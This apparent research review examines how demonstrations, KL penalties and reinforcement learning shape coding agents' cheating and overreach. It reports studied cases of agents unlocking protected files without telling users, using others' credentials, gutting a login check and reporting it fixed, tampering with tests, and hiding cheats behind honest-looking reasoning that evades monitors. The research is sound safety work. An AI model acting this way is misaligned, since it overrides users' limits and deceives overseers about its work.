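In a separate experiment, the team added a monitor to Qwen-Turbo's reinforcement learning. The monitor read each run's commands, network requests and edits, and penalised suspicious ones, such as opening the published fix. Without the monitor in training, 37.8% of runs on three benchmarks used a shortcut that it recognised, and 28.6% used one and passed. With it, those figures fell to 1.3% and 0.6%, and the share of runs that passed without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

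The same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to measure them, so any shortcut it missed would count as legitimate work. The team tried to limit this by reviewing new runs during training and adding the tricks they found to the monitor's list. The experiment shows that penalising particular behaviour can work where rewarding passing tests alone does not, and that the penalty does not rely on the reference policy being well behaved.

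### Which kinds of overreach are common

The results differ sharply between privilege escalation, test tampering and unrequested changes, and within each kind as well.

| Kind | What the agent did | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation | Ran commands as administrator | 0 of about 143 runs | Qu and colleagues |
| | Used a colleague's login | 1–6% | Lim and Neo |
| | Collected credentials it didn't need | 9–27% | Qu and colleagues |
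| | Got around a read-only file | 87–94% | Lim and Neo |
| Test tampering | Gamed a test | 1 of about 264 runs | Qu and colleagues |
| | Changed tests or expected results | 3.69% | *The Verification Horizon* |
| | Changed the test set-up | 8.25% | *The Verification Horizon* |
| Unrequested change | Edited files when asked only questions | 6–31% | Lim and Neo |
| | Deleted too much while tidying | 8–36% | Qu and colleagues |
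| | Changed configuration beyond the task | 0–45% | Qu and colleagues |

Models seem most careful about acts with an obvious name, such as becoming administrator or borrowing someone's account, and least careful about acts that look like routine maintenance. The read-only file fits this pattern because the agents usually described unlocking it as a repair.

No administrator commands appeared in 143 runs, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, five times the limit of 1 in 250 that applies when the reference policy solves 40% of tasks honestly. Qu and colleagues also suspect that their rules can miss the types of overreach they never detected, such as an agent writing to a remote service whose activity was not recorded.

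The count of one test-gaming case depends partly on how test gaming is defined. In one scenario, a test fails with an "unauthorized" error and the user asks the agent to make it pass. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the program's login check to let everyone through, left a comment where the real check should go, and reported the problem as fixed. Qu and colleagues classify this as bypassing a safety measure, which happened in 3% to 37% of runs depending on the software, but an engineer reviewing the change might call it cheating the test. A pass/fail reward would also reinforce this sort of act, whereas deleting too many files usually has no effect on the reward.

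### Misjudging the limits or waiting to be told

Agents often overreach less when someone states the limits. This may be because they already avoid exceeding their authority but misjudge where it ends, or because they obey stated limits but make little effort to infer unstated ones.

When Qu and colleagues removed the consent text, Claude Code's overreach rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. All three comparisons used 76 hand-picked scenarios, and the results were not very stable. In a second version of the set, MiniMax-M2.7 overreached in 6.6% of runs without the consent text, rather than 21.1%.

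In the main benchmark, which varied the wording, the files and other features together, the effect nearly vanished. GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of runs with no statement of limits, 12.2% with a hint in the project's README file, and 11.8% when the prompt explicitly put actions out of scope. Differences this small could be due to chance. In one run with explicit limits, OpenHands deleted a file marked "do not delete".

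Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in a more recent study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave each of three agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. A typical request was to delete stale files for a range of tickets, with no mention that only the user's own files could be deleted. Claude Code made changes outside the permitted scope in 13 of the 128 tasks, Qwen Code in 24 and Codex in 54. The researchers then reran every task with an added sentence naming the permitted environment, owner and component, and none of the 384 new runs went out of scope.

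This is weaker evidence than it seems that agents respect authority and merely misjudge it, because most of the time they had no means of judging it. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the original runs, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Separate models that decide whether to approve an agent's actions also approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions, and didn't block them significantly more often than authorised ones. The added sentence told the agents which items to pick, so it clarified the task as well as prohibiting actions. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of tasks with the sentence and 25% without it.

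Still, an agent with a firm norm against exceeding its authority might have asked whose files it could delete, or started with the user's own. These agents mostly picked an interpretation and went ahead. Between 31% and 75% of requests led to an out-of-scope proposal when the agent had to work out the targets from a broad description, compared with at most 3% when the request named its target.

The read-only file is a better test because the agent could see a sign of the limit. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra tried to make the file writable, but the computer blocked the change. It then found that the file had been flagged as unchangeable, which normally has to be done on purpose. It cleared the flag, edited the file and never mentioned this to the user again. When Lim and Neo repeated all 100 sessions with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra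 and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection altogether.

This fits the second explanation better, at least for those two models. They rarely stopped at the lock itself but always obeyed a written rule about it. One can reasonably defend the original behaviour, since the user had asked for a feature that required the edit and files sometimes become read-only by accident. That defence is much weaker once the agent has found a flag that someone set deliberately.

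Kimi K3 fits neither explanation. It got around the protection in 13 of 100 runs even with the written rule in place. In one of those runs, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and wrote that it had to "work around it".

For a KL penalty, the two explanations have the same consequence. If the training prompt doesn't mention read-only files and the reference unlocks them 90% of the time, a policy that always unlocks them diverges from it by only about 0.1 nats. At β = 0.1, that reduces the reward by 0.01. A developer could state the limits in every training prompt, which would lower the reference's rate on those prompts and make the penalty much stronger. But 384 clean runs show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 128, and even the loosest threshold calculated earlier is lower than that. The trained model might also learn to hold back only when the prompt states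 the limits, and users often leave them out.

### Models with supervised training only

Very few studies measure overreach in a model that has had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no reinforcement learning, and none of the agent studies above does. The closest result is from *Countdown-Code* (2026), which finds that Qwen3-8B exploited the tests in short programming problems at a rate of 3% after a further round of SFT and 17% after reinforcement learning. However, Qwen3-8B's developer had already post-trained it before either step. The experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which a lightly trained model tried to overwrite its tests in 0.02% of cases, also used simple problems and gave the model little reason to cheat.

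These figures are lower than most of those for finished agents, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to reveal much about the effect of reinforcement learning. A short programming problem doesn't include a colleague's login, a locked file or an `.env.old`. The rates of privilege escalation and unrequested changes in purely supervised agents are unknown.

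## What do agent demonstrations teach about permissions and scope?

Agent demonstrations mostly teach a model to finish tasks. They rarely show an agent asking for permission, leaving something alone or admitting failure, because developers usually select runs by their results and record them on machines where the agent may do anything. A model trained to imitate these runs often becomes both the starting policy and the reference policy for reinforcement learning, so both policies have the same gaps.

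### How developers make a demonstration set

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins with about 32,000 tasks that a program can check, assembled from more than 3,000 Python projects. Over half were real bugs from GitHub, and the researchers created the rest by breaking working code. Each task has a description of the bug, a correct fix known as the *gold patch*, tests that fail while the bug is present, and usually others that should pass both before and after the fix. The project sits in a Docker container, an isolated copy of a computer system that the developer can discard afterwards.

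A stronger model, the *teacher*, then attempts the tasks. Tao and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from Alibaba, and allowed it 100 turns per attempt. Its four tools let it run commands, edit files, write out its reasoning and end the attempt.

Next comes outcome filtering. *SWE-smith* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which a smaller *student* model trains only on the runs that solved their tasks. Training makes each piece of text that the teacher wrote more probable for the student, given everything that came before it in the run. In symbols, it minimises

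−Σ ln π(aₜ | hₜ),

where π is the student, aₜ is what the teacher wrote at step t and hₜ is the run up to that point. Every step counts equally, so a command that deleted a stray file teaches as much per word as the edit that fixed the bug.

Tao and colleagues search the terminal output for error messages and leave the action that caused each one out of the sum, which raised scores by about two percentage points. A possible drawback arises when an agent fails to install a package because it lacks permission, then succeeds with an administrator's password. If the search catches the "permission denied" message, the student learns nothing from the blocked attempt but still learns to imitate the use of the password.

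### What outcome filtering keeps

Suppose the teacher attempts `split_bill` twice, and the filter runs the tests as the teacher left them. In one run, the teacher loosens the test, everything passes, and the filter adds the run to the training set. In the other, three repairs fail, and the teacher reports that it couldn't fix the rounding and has left the test alone. The tests fail, so the filter discards the run. The student therefore trains on the tampering but not on the honest report.

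If, as in the earlier figures, the teacher tampers in 0.1% of runs and fixes the bug honestly in 40%, then out of 100,000 runs the filter keeps 40,000 honest fixes and 100 tampered ones. Tampering rises from 0.1% of the runs to 0.25% of the demonstrations. On the harder bug, which the teacher fixes honestly in 0.01% of runs, the filter keeps 10 honest fixes and 100 tampered ones, so 91% of the demonstrations show tampering.

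These are close to the earlier rates for the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, which favours passing runs in much the same way. A student that imitated its data perfectly would begin reinforcement learning with roughly the tampering rate that the penalty was supposed to prevent, and the penalty would then do little to reduce it. A real student learns habits across many tasks, so it might not tamper with the hard bug 91% of the time. But an average over the data set would hide the problem, because with equal numbers of attempts at the two bugs, only 0.5% of the kept runs would show tampering.

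Some developers now filter runs on more than whether they passed. Tao and colleagues removed about 500 low-quality runs from 14,600 that had passed, including some in which the agent cheated by modifying tests. Their 8-billion-parameter student model's score rose from 40.4% to 41.0%. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a set of 207,489 runs from NVIDIA, also excludes runs in which the agent altered the test suite.

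Developers have also begun to keep failed runs. *Orchard* (2026) notes that most earlier work kept only successful runs, and its own dataset contains 32,500 failed runs and 74,600 successful ones. When Ahmad and colleagues trained a student model on both kinds, it solved 57.1% of the issues in a multilingual benchmark, compared with 49.6% for a student trained only on successes. So developers don't need to discard every failed run to train a capable agent, and doing so may make the agent worse.

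Keeping failed runs doesn't necessarily bring back the honest report, though. Ahmad and colleagues discard any run that ends without a code change, which would exclude an agent that stopped to ask whether it could install a package. Tao and colleagues kept failed runs only if the agent had found the right file. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to rewarding restraint. Its criteria are whether a run is intelligible, whether the agent responds to evidence from its environment, and whether the interaction is worth learning from. Uncovering a new constraint counts as progress, so a run in which the agent found a locked file and stopped might be kept. But these criteria don't cover whether the agent had permission for what it did.

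### Wrong fixes that passed the tests

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked how many passing demonstrations contain a wrong fix. Its main audit used 5,016 runs released by *SWE-smith*, which had been used to train the open coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B. Every run had passed its tests. Rajan recovered the submitted patch from 3,973 of them, set aside 280 that matched the gold patch, and selected one differing run per task from 12 projects, which produced 873 usable comparisons.

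For each one, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which inputs the bug report described. Rajan ran the script twice with the gold patch, to exclude results that vary by chance, and once with the patch from the demonstration. For `split_bill`, a script might divide 10.00 among three people and then among seven. A patch that returned the right shares only for three people would fail on the second input.

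In 530 cases (60.7%), the two patches behaved differently on at least one input. Many of these differences may be acceptable, since a bug report doesn't specify what a program should do in every situation. In 169 cases (19.4%), the patches differed on an input that the report described. Even these differences could be as trivial as the order of a list.

Claude Opus 5.5 therefore reviewed the 169 cases and judged 60 of the patches to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The review covered only patches that had behaved differently, so it could not find wrong fixes among the rest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same cases without seeing those verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% counting only patches that both models judged wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did.

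No person labelled any of the cases. Models from one family wrote the scripts and did the reviews, so they may share blind spots. Testing a dozen inputs can also miss a bug. The gold patch isn't a perfect standard either, since 15 of the harmless patches followed the bug report more closely than it did.

By the same method, 26 of 485 tested patches (5.4%) were wrong in R2E-Gym, another public training set. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 (2.3%) were wrong, but Rajan used a stricter review for that dataset, so the lower rate doesn't show that its data is cleaner. Eight more of its patches failed one model's screening but received no final review, and counting them all as wrong would raise the rate to 4.4%.

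A wrong fix can be a deliberate cheat or an ordinary mistake. Of the 60 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data, one skips the exact path that the test checks, and another checks for the test's random seeds and looks up the answers in a built-in table. These two are hard to explain as accidents. But a third loads only 400 of 589 components, and a fourth drops a security check from a login service, and both could be mistakes. In the Open-SWE-Traces sample, seven of the nine wrong fixes were partial or broke something else, and the other two passed because the tests checked only unrelated work. Rajan doesn't report how many wrong fixes were deliberate, so 6.9% is not a rate of cheating.

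An incomplete fix gives the student a bad example for one kind of bug, while a table of answers can teach it a trick that works on any test with predictable inputs. Even a small share of such tricks could matter, since cheating in *Countdown-Code* became much more common during reinforcement learning. The audit also examines the final code rather than how the agent produced it, so a run that fixed `split_bill` correctly would look perfect even if the agent had used an administrator's password or deleted `.env.old`.

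### A sandbox with nobody to ask

Better filtering can only select from the runs that the teacher produced, and the teacher has little reason to hold back in a disposable container, where the files don't belong to a colleague and a mistake has no lasting effect. Tao and colleagues supplied four tools, none of which lets the agent ask a person a question. They also kept only projects that built successfully and passed basic tests, which would tend to exclude a `split_bill` project with a missing system package before the teacher was run on it.

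If a package is missing, installing it is usually right, because the developer set up the container for the agent to change. A model may be trained on thousands of runs in which the agent was entitled to use every command that worked. Those runs fit the rule "do whatever the task needs" just as well as "do whatever the task needs, if you have permission". The rules differ only on a machine where some useful actions are off limits, and the demonstrations include no such machine. Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator faces the same difficulty with events that have never happened.

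The student may have learned restraint earlier, since many SFT runs start from a model that its developer has already post-trained. But that earlier training can also have gaps. For example, the safety data for Claude 4 contained almost no tool use.

### Removing the answers from a project's history

Tao and colleagues' experience illustrates the difference between removing a shortcut and teaching a model not to take it. Their teacher model sometimes searched a project's Git history for the solution. Git records every saved version of the code, and the copies used for training could contain versions from after the bug report, including the one with the real fix.

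For real bugs, the researchers deleted all versions and messages dated after the report. For bugs they had planted, the earlier, working version contained the answer, so they deleted the entire history. The share of usable runs fell from 31% to 30%, and the average run lengthened from 61.8 to 62.5 turns. These figures come from only 100 tasks, so the true effect could be zero.

The effect on the students' benchmark scores was larger. Copies of SWE-bench Verified released before September 3, 2025 could also contain the answers. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 57.6% of the issues on those copies and 52.6% on the corrected ones. The 8-billion-parameter student solved 44.4% and 42.2%, respectively. The benchmark has 500 issues, so the differences are 25 and 11 issues, and some of that could be due to chance.

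The researchers attribute the students' higher scores to reading the history. If they are right, the students used answers they found there, even though their training runs had contained none. Deleting the answers kept the shortcut out of the demonstrations, but it gave the students no example of an agent leaving an available answer alone.

Ahmad and colleagues instead scan the commands after each run. They discard any run that used certain Git commands, or that used more ordinary ones suspiciously. This removes examples of searching as well as the answers, but it still supplies few examples of an agent deciding not to search.

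### Teachers pass on more than their visible actions

A model trained on a teacher model's outputs may pick up the teacher's unwanted behavior even when every example of that behavior has been filtered out. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer deleting things. They had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans.

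The researchers tested this student on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file that it could delete, archive or flag for review. Its first substantive action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. That rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across training runs.

In a more realistic version, the agent could investigate first, and its actions were then carried out in a simulated environment. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned to take reversible actions on the same tasks. When a prompt explicitly prohibited destruction, students mostly obeyed, with destruction rates of 0% to 3% in nearly every test. This resembles the finding that agents often respect stated limits but overstep unstated ones, and the ambiguous tasks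 are much like the one with `.env.old`.

Dang and colleagues don't know how the preference gets through. The filter itself may convey it. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so which tasks remained may partly reflect the teacher's preference on the others.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* found something similar with about 1,000 synthetic agent runs, in which the agent sometimes terminated other agents' processes or used resources without authorisation. Training Llama 3.3 70B on these runs raised the rate at which it leaked confidential information from 4.6% of tests to 24.9%. Training on the same runs with the harmful steps removed gave almost the same rate, 24.6%, while runs written to be harmless from the start gave 15.5%. The leaking test used a single prompt, so these numbers might not hold for other prompts.

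Both experiments used teachers that researchers had trained or instructed to misbehave, and an ordinary teacher's milder tendencies might transfer much less. But ordinary teachers do have such tendencies. GLM-4.6, one of the two teachers that Song and colleagues used, overreached in all four products that Qu and colleagues tested. Choosing a well-behaved teacher may therefore be more effective than using a careless one and correcting for its demonstrations afterward.

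### Harmless demonstrations and harmful requests

Demonstrations can also weaken restraint that a model already has. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five post-trained models on harmless demonstrations of completing tasks by using websites or writing code. They then tested the models on harmless tasks and on harmful ones, such as buying illegal goods or deleting critical system files. Each cell in the table shows the rate before and after training.

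| Model and type of demonstration | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
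| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Completion of harmful tasks rose in every row. Refusals fell in all five code comparisons but in only one of the three web comparisons. After training, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more harmful web tasks but also completed far more of them, probably because they had become better at operating websites.

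Llama's results on code are stronger evidence of weakened restraint. Its score on harmless tasks didn't change, but it completed many more harmful tasks and refused far fewer of them. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the harmless tasks took place in a simulated household and the harmful tasks involved operating systems and networks.

Skill alone can have this effect without any training. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five models written instructions for harmless procedures. Accuracy on harmless tasks rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points, but the agents also took unsafe actions on a larger share of harmful requests. The models' weights stayed the same, so they can't have unlearned how to refuse. In 24 of 50 runs that became unsafe with the instructions, the agent never achieved the harmful goal. Completion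 rates like those in the table can therefore miss unsafe behaviour.

### Why the first words matter

Hahm and colleagues trace the loss of refusals to the first few tokens of a response. Before the training, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of those on the code tasks began with "I can't". A model that begins this way will probably go on to refuse. The web demonstrations teach the model to respond with an action instead. After training on them, Llama assigned much higher probability to opening tokens that carry out the task, even when the task was harmful.

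To test this explanation, the researchers started each of the trained Llama model's responses with "I can't". On the web tasks, refusals of harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%. (The starting rate in this test differs from the one in the table.) On the code tasks, they rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%. The model's success on harmless web tasks also fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

Their proposed remedy, PING (Prefix Injection Guard), searches for a better opening. In each of 20 rounds, a language model generates five openings, and the researchers score each by how many harmless tasks the agent completes and how many harmful ones it refuses. The best openings guide the next round. The top-scoring opening raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on code tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by about 1.8%.

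The success of such a small change suggests that the models can still recognise harmful requests. Their internal activity showed further signs of this, as it continued to respond to phrases such as "hacking tools". But PING doesn't alter the model's weights, so a reference policy would benefit only if the developer used the inserted opening with it too.

### Obeying a harmful request is different from overreaching

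An agent that deletes a system file because the user told it to has caused harm but hasn't exceeded its instructions. A perfectly obedient agent could fail every one of these tests and still never touch `.env.old`. As with the refusal tests on base models, passing these tests wouldn't show that an agent would act with restraint on a harmless task such as fixing `split_bill`.

The web agents' prompt included the instruction "try your best not to reject user's demand". The prompt was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the change on its own, but it makes the refusal rates a poor measure of what the models would do under neutral instructions.

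If the explanation about opening words is right, the result is still relevant to overreach. "May I use the administrator's password?" and "I couldn't fix this" don't begin with an action either, so training on demonstrations that nearly always begin with one could make such responses rarer. The KL penalty would then discourage restraint. If the reference rarely asked for permission, a policy that always asked would incur as large a penalty as one that always committed an equally rare act of tampering. Hahm and colleagues didn't test requests for permission or honest reports of failure, so this remains a prediction.

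Dang and colleagues' control students provide more direct and fairly reassuring evidence about harmless tasks. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks destroyed something in 5.4% of episodes, slightly less than the original model's 6.4%. The student whose teacher had learned reversible actions did so in 11.2%. Imitating a harmless teacher therefore had a much smaller effect than imitating one that tended to delete things, at least for a small model trained on a few hundred short plans.

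## Does a low starting rate of cheating survive reinforcement learning?

A low starting rate of cheating often doesn't survive reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a model at first tried to tamper with its tests in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, but training raised that to most attempts. Other models stayed honest under similar training. Whether they would stay honest on a new task depends on why they did so here, and so far the evidence suggests that they missed chances to cheat and succeeded through honest work, more than that they had a norm against cheating.

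### From 1 attempt in 1,100 to 4 in 5

The clearest case comes from *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 992 medium and hard programming problems, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They call the starting model the "Base Model", but Alibaba had already post-trained it.

Each prompt named the function that would check the solution, and a flaw in the training software let a solution replace that function with its own. Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated this way or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. In all three training runs, the model found the cheat within about 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to new problems were wrong but passed a check that the model had written itself. Another 14% were correct but still replaced the checking function.

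As a control, the researchers trained the model in the same way without the flaw. It cheated about 0% of the time, so practice at programming didn't cause the change. They also gave the checking function other names in the final evaluation, which showed that the model had not just memorised one name. Finally, they tried two prompts that left less room for misunderstanding. One explained that the function raises an error when a test fails, and the other warned that writing a function of that name would overwrite the one used for checking. The model learned to cheat with both prompts, but with the first it cheated only about 21% of the time. They ran each of these variations only once.

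A starting rate of 0.09% gave so little protection because training involved so many attempts. Each step used 256 attempts, 16 for each of 16 problems. At the starting rate, the model would try the cheat about once every four steps, or about 18 times in the first 80. If a cheat passes on a problem where the other 15 attempts fail, its score is 3.9 standard deviations above the average for the 16 attempts, and training reinforces it strongly.

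*Steering RL Training* gives no KL coefficient. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a longer study of the same model and environment, used a KL penalty with β = 0.001. The model learned to cheat in all ten runs without a monitor. This is unsurprising because the penalty was so weak. At this β, replacing the checker every time lowers the reward by about 0.007 points, while passing the tests added 3.

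### Cheating on problems the model could solve

The formula for the KL optimum also predicts that cheating will take over only where honest success is rare. In *Steering RL Training*, cheating spread further. At most 7% of the final answers didn't replace the checker, while 14% were correct and replaced it. At least two-thirds of the correct answers therefore included an unnecessary cheat.

One likely reason is that the same weights handle every problem, so a habit learned on hard problems carries over to easier ones. Another is that a model often has to choose an approach before it can tell whether the approach will work. The earlier figure of 0.25% tampering, for a task that the reference solves honestly 40% of the time, assumed that training could pick out the successful honest attempts and make only those more likely. Suppose instead that the model can only choose between trying honestly,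 which works 40% of the time, and tampering, which always works. The formula then applies to the average reward of each approach. With β = 0.1 and a starting rate of 0.1%,

odds of tampering = (0.001/0.999) × exp((1 − 0.4)/0.1) ≈ 0.40.

The best policy now tampers in 29% of runs instead of 0.25%. Honest attempts would have to succeed about 77% of the time to keep tampering to 1% or less. Real training falls between these two cases because it improves a model's honest work, but slowly on hard problems.

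Wong and colleagues also tested removing the reward for successful cheating. They used the true tests to identify every wrong answer that had passed by replacing the checker, and dropped these answers from training. Four of ten runs still learned to cheat. The filter had kept correct answers that also replaced the checker, and these still earned the full reward. It had also removed many of the wrong answers that replaced the checker, which probably made replacing it appear more closely linked to success than it was. Training can therefore reinforce an unnecessary act that accompanies good work, and it might reinforce deleting `.env.old` in the same way.

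### What about 190 bad demonstrations can do

Qwen3-4B occasionally tried to cheat before its training began. *Countdown-Code* examines where such a tendency might come from. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each exactly once, to reach a target such as 57. The model receives two files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the answer and one with the test, and returns both.

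The researchers score each attempt twice. The *proxy reward* is 1 if the returned test passes. The *true reward*, which they never use in training, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. An attempt counts as cheating if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. They can therefore count cheating exactly, which is rare in this field. It is less clear that the cheating is unauthorised, because in the prompt they ask the model for edited versions of both files, tell it that only a passing test earns a reward, and never forbid it to edit the test.

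The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They describe these models as instruction-tuned but also call them "base". Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then added a stage of SFT before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and they kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. Filtering by test result let these solutions through, as it has let wrong fixes into public datasets.

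The models still almost never cheated after SFT, but several began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that figure is based on its most predictable answers, and it cheated 85% of the time with ordinary random sampling. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

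To check that the cheating demonstrations were responsible, the researchers removed them and repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model then hardly ever cheated, so SFT itself was not the problem. It solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other method they tried for reducing cheating.

The starting rates of cheating looked much the same with and without the cheating demonstrations. But reinforcement learning in this experiment involved more than 100,000 attempts, so it could reward cheating that was too rare for a short test to detect.

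### How many demonstrations, and of what kind

Another experiment fixed the training set at 2,000 demonstrations and varied the share that contained cheating. The table shows roughly how often each model cheated by the end of reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% of demonstrations cheat | 10% or 20% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

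A larger share of cheating demonstrations made cheating start sooner in all three models, and in the two Qwen models it also led to more cheating by the end. The share of cheating demonstrations may matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% when about 190 of its 15,599 demonstrations showed cheating, but reached 80% when 100 of 2,000 did. However, the smaller set also had far fewer honest solutions, so the model trained on it may have been worse at the puzzle.

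The results for Qwen2.5-3B suggest that honest demonstrations can reduce cheating. The model cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only 19% when it first went through SFT on the set with 5% cheating. The honest demonstrations may have improved its puzzle-solving enough to make cheating less useful.

The models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the demonstrations, almost always replaced the test with one that accepts any answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning alone, left the test untouched and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The researchers conclude that demonstrations teach a particular method as well as a tendency to cheat. But they compared two different models, so size or earlier training could also have contributed.

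Cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems that the models had not trained on. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share written only to fit those tests rose during puzzle training from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A language model judged the solutions, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial. A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks may therefore rise even if the loophole in training is in a different set.

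### A request not to cheat, and a KL penalty

The settings listed in *Countdown-Code* include no KL coefficient, so we can't tell from its results whether a KL penalty would have helped. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, compared several values of the coefficient, β, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They repeated an Anthropic experiment with four open models. Two were Olmo 3 models trained with SFT but not reinforcement learning, which makes them unusually good examples of a purely supervised starting policy. The others were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, both fully post-trained.

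The researchers chose competition problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The training software had three loopholes that let a model fake a passing result. The researchers described these loopholes in the prompt and explicitly asked the model not to use them. Even so, all four models learned to cheat at most of the β values tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). However, the researchers could not get GPT-OSS-120B to cheat consistently, and in one run the larger Olmo model learned to cheat and then stopped.

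In a wider set of runs with that Olmo model, which included β = 0.1, the model learned the cheats faster when β was lower. The penalty therefore had some effect, but the formula suggests that none of these values was large enough to prevent the cheating. Passing the tests earned 4 points, which offsets 40 nats even at β = 0.1, or at least 20 if training rescaled rewards within each group. Even 20 nats could be enough to make an act routine when the reference commits it only once in 485 million runs. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about a much stronger penalty, which might also stop the model from learning to solve the problems.

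Finished agents often obey an explicit written limit, as the tests with read-only files showed, but those tests did not reward agents for breaking it. Here the reward favoured cheating, and training eventually overrode the request not to cheat.

In *Countdown-Code*, adding an instruction not to change the test to the prompt during reinforcement learning held Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating below 20%. But a strict version of the instruction reduced the model's honest success to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Subtracting part of the reward whenever the model cheated also held cheating below 20%, while honest success continued to improve.

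### Cheating without mentioning it

Golechha and colleagues found an unexpected side effect of the KL penalty. When they trained Olmo models without the penalty, the models tended to discuss the cheat in their written reasoning before using it. With the penalty set to β = 0.02, the models more often reasoned about solving the problem properly and then submitted a cheat anyway. In one comparison, the two runs cheated at similar rates, and the models in both were told that their reasoning must match their answer. The researchers had compared only a few runs at that point and did not claim a general effect.

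One possible explanation is that the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the code, while the reward for passing depends only on the code. If the reference rarely writes about faking a result, a policy that does so incurs a penalty for its reasoning. If the policy can produce the cheat without planning it in words, it can avoid that part of the penalty by writing the kind of reasoning the reference would write. The penalty then favours cheating that looks like honest work until the final step. EleutherAI similarly found that most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning.

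This is a serious drawback for a developer who uses another model to read the reasoning and catch cheating. But the runs with unspoken cheating showed less misbehaviour on unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised the cheats instead of reasoning their way to them.

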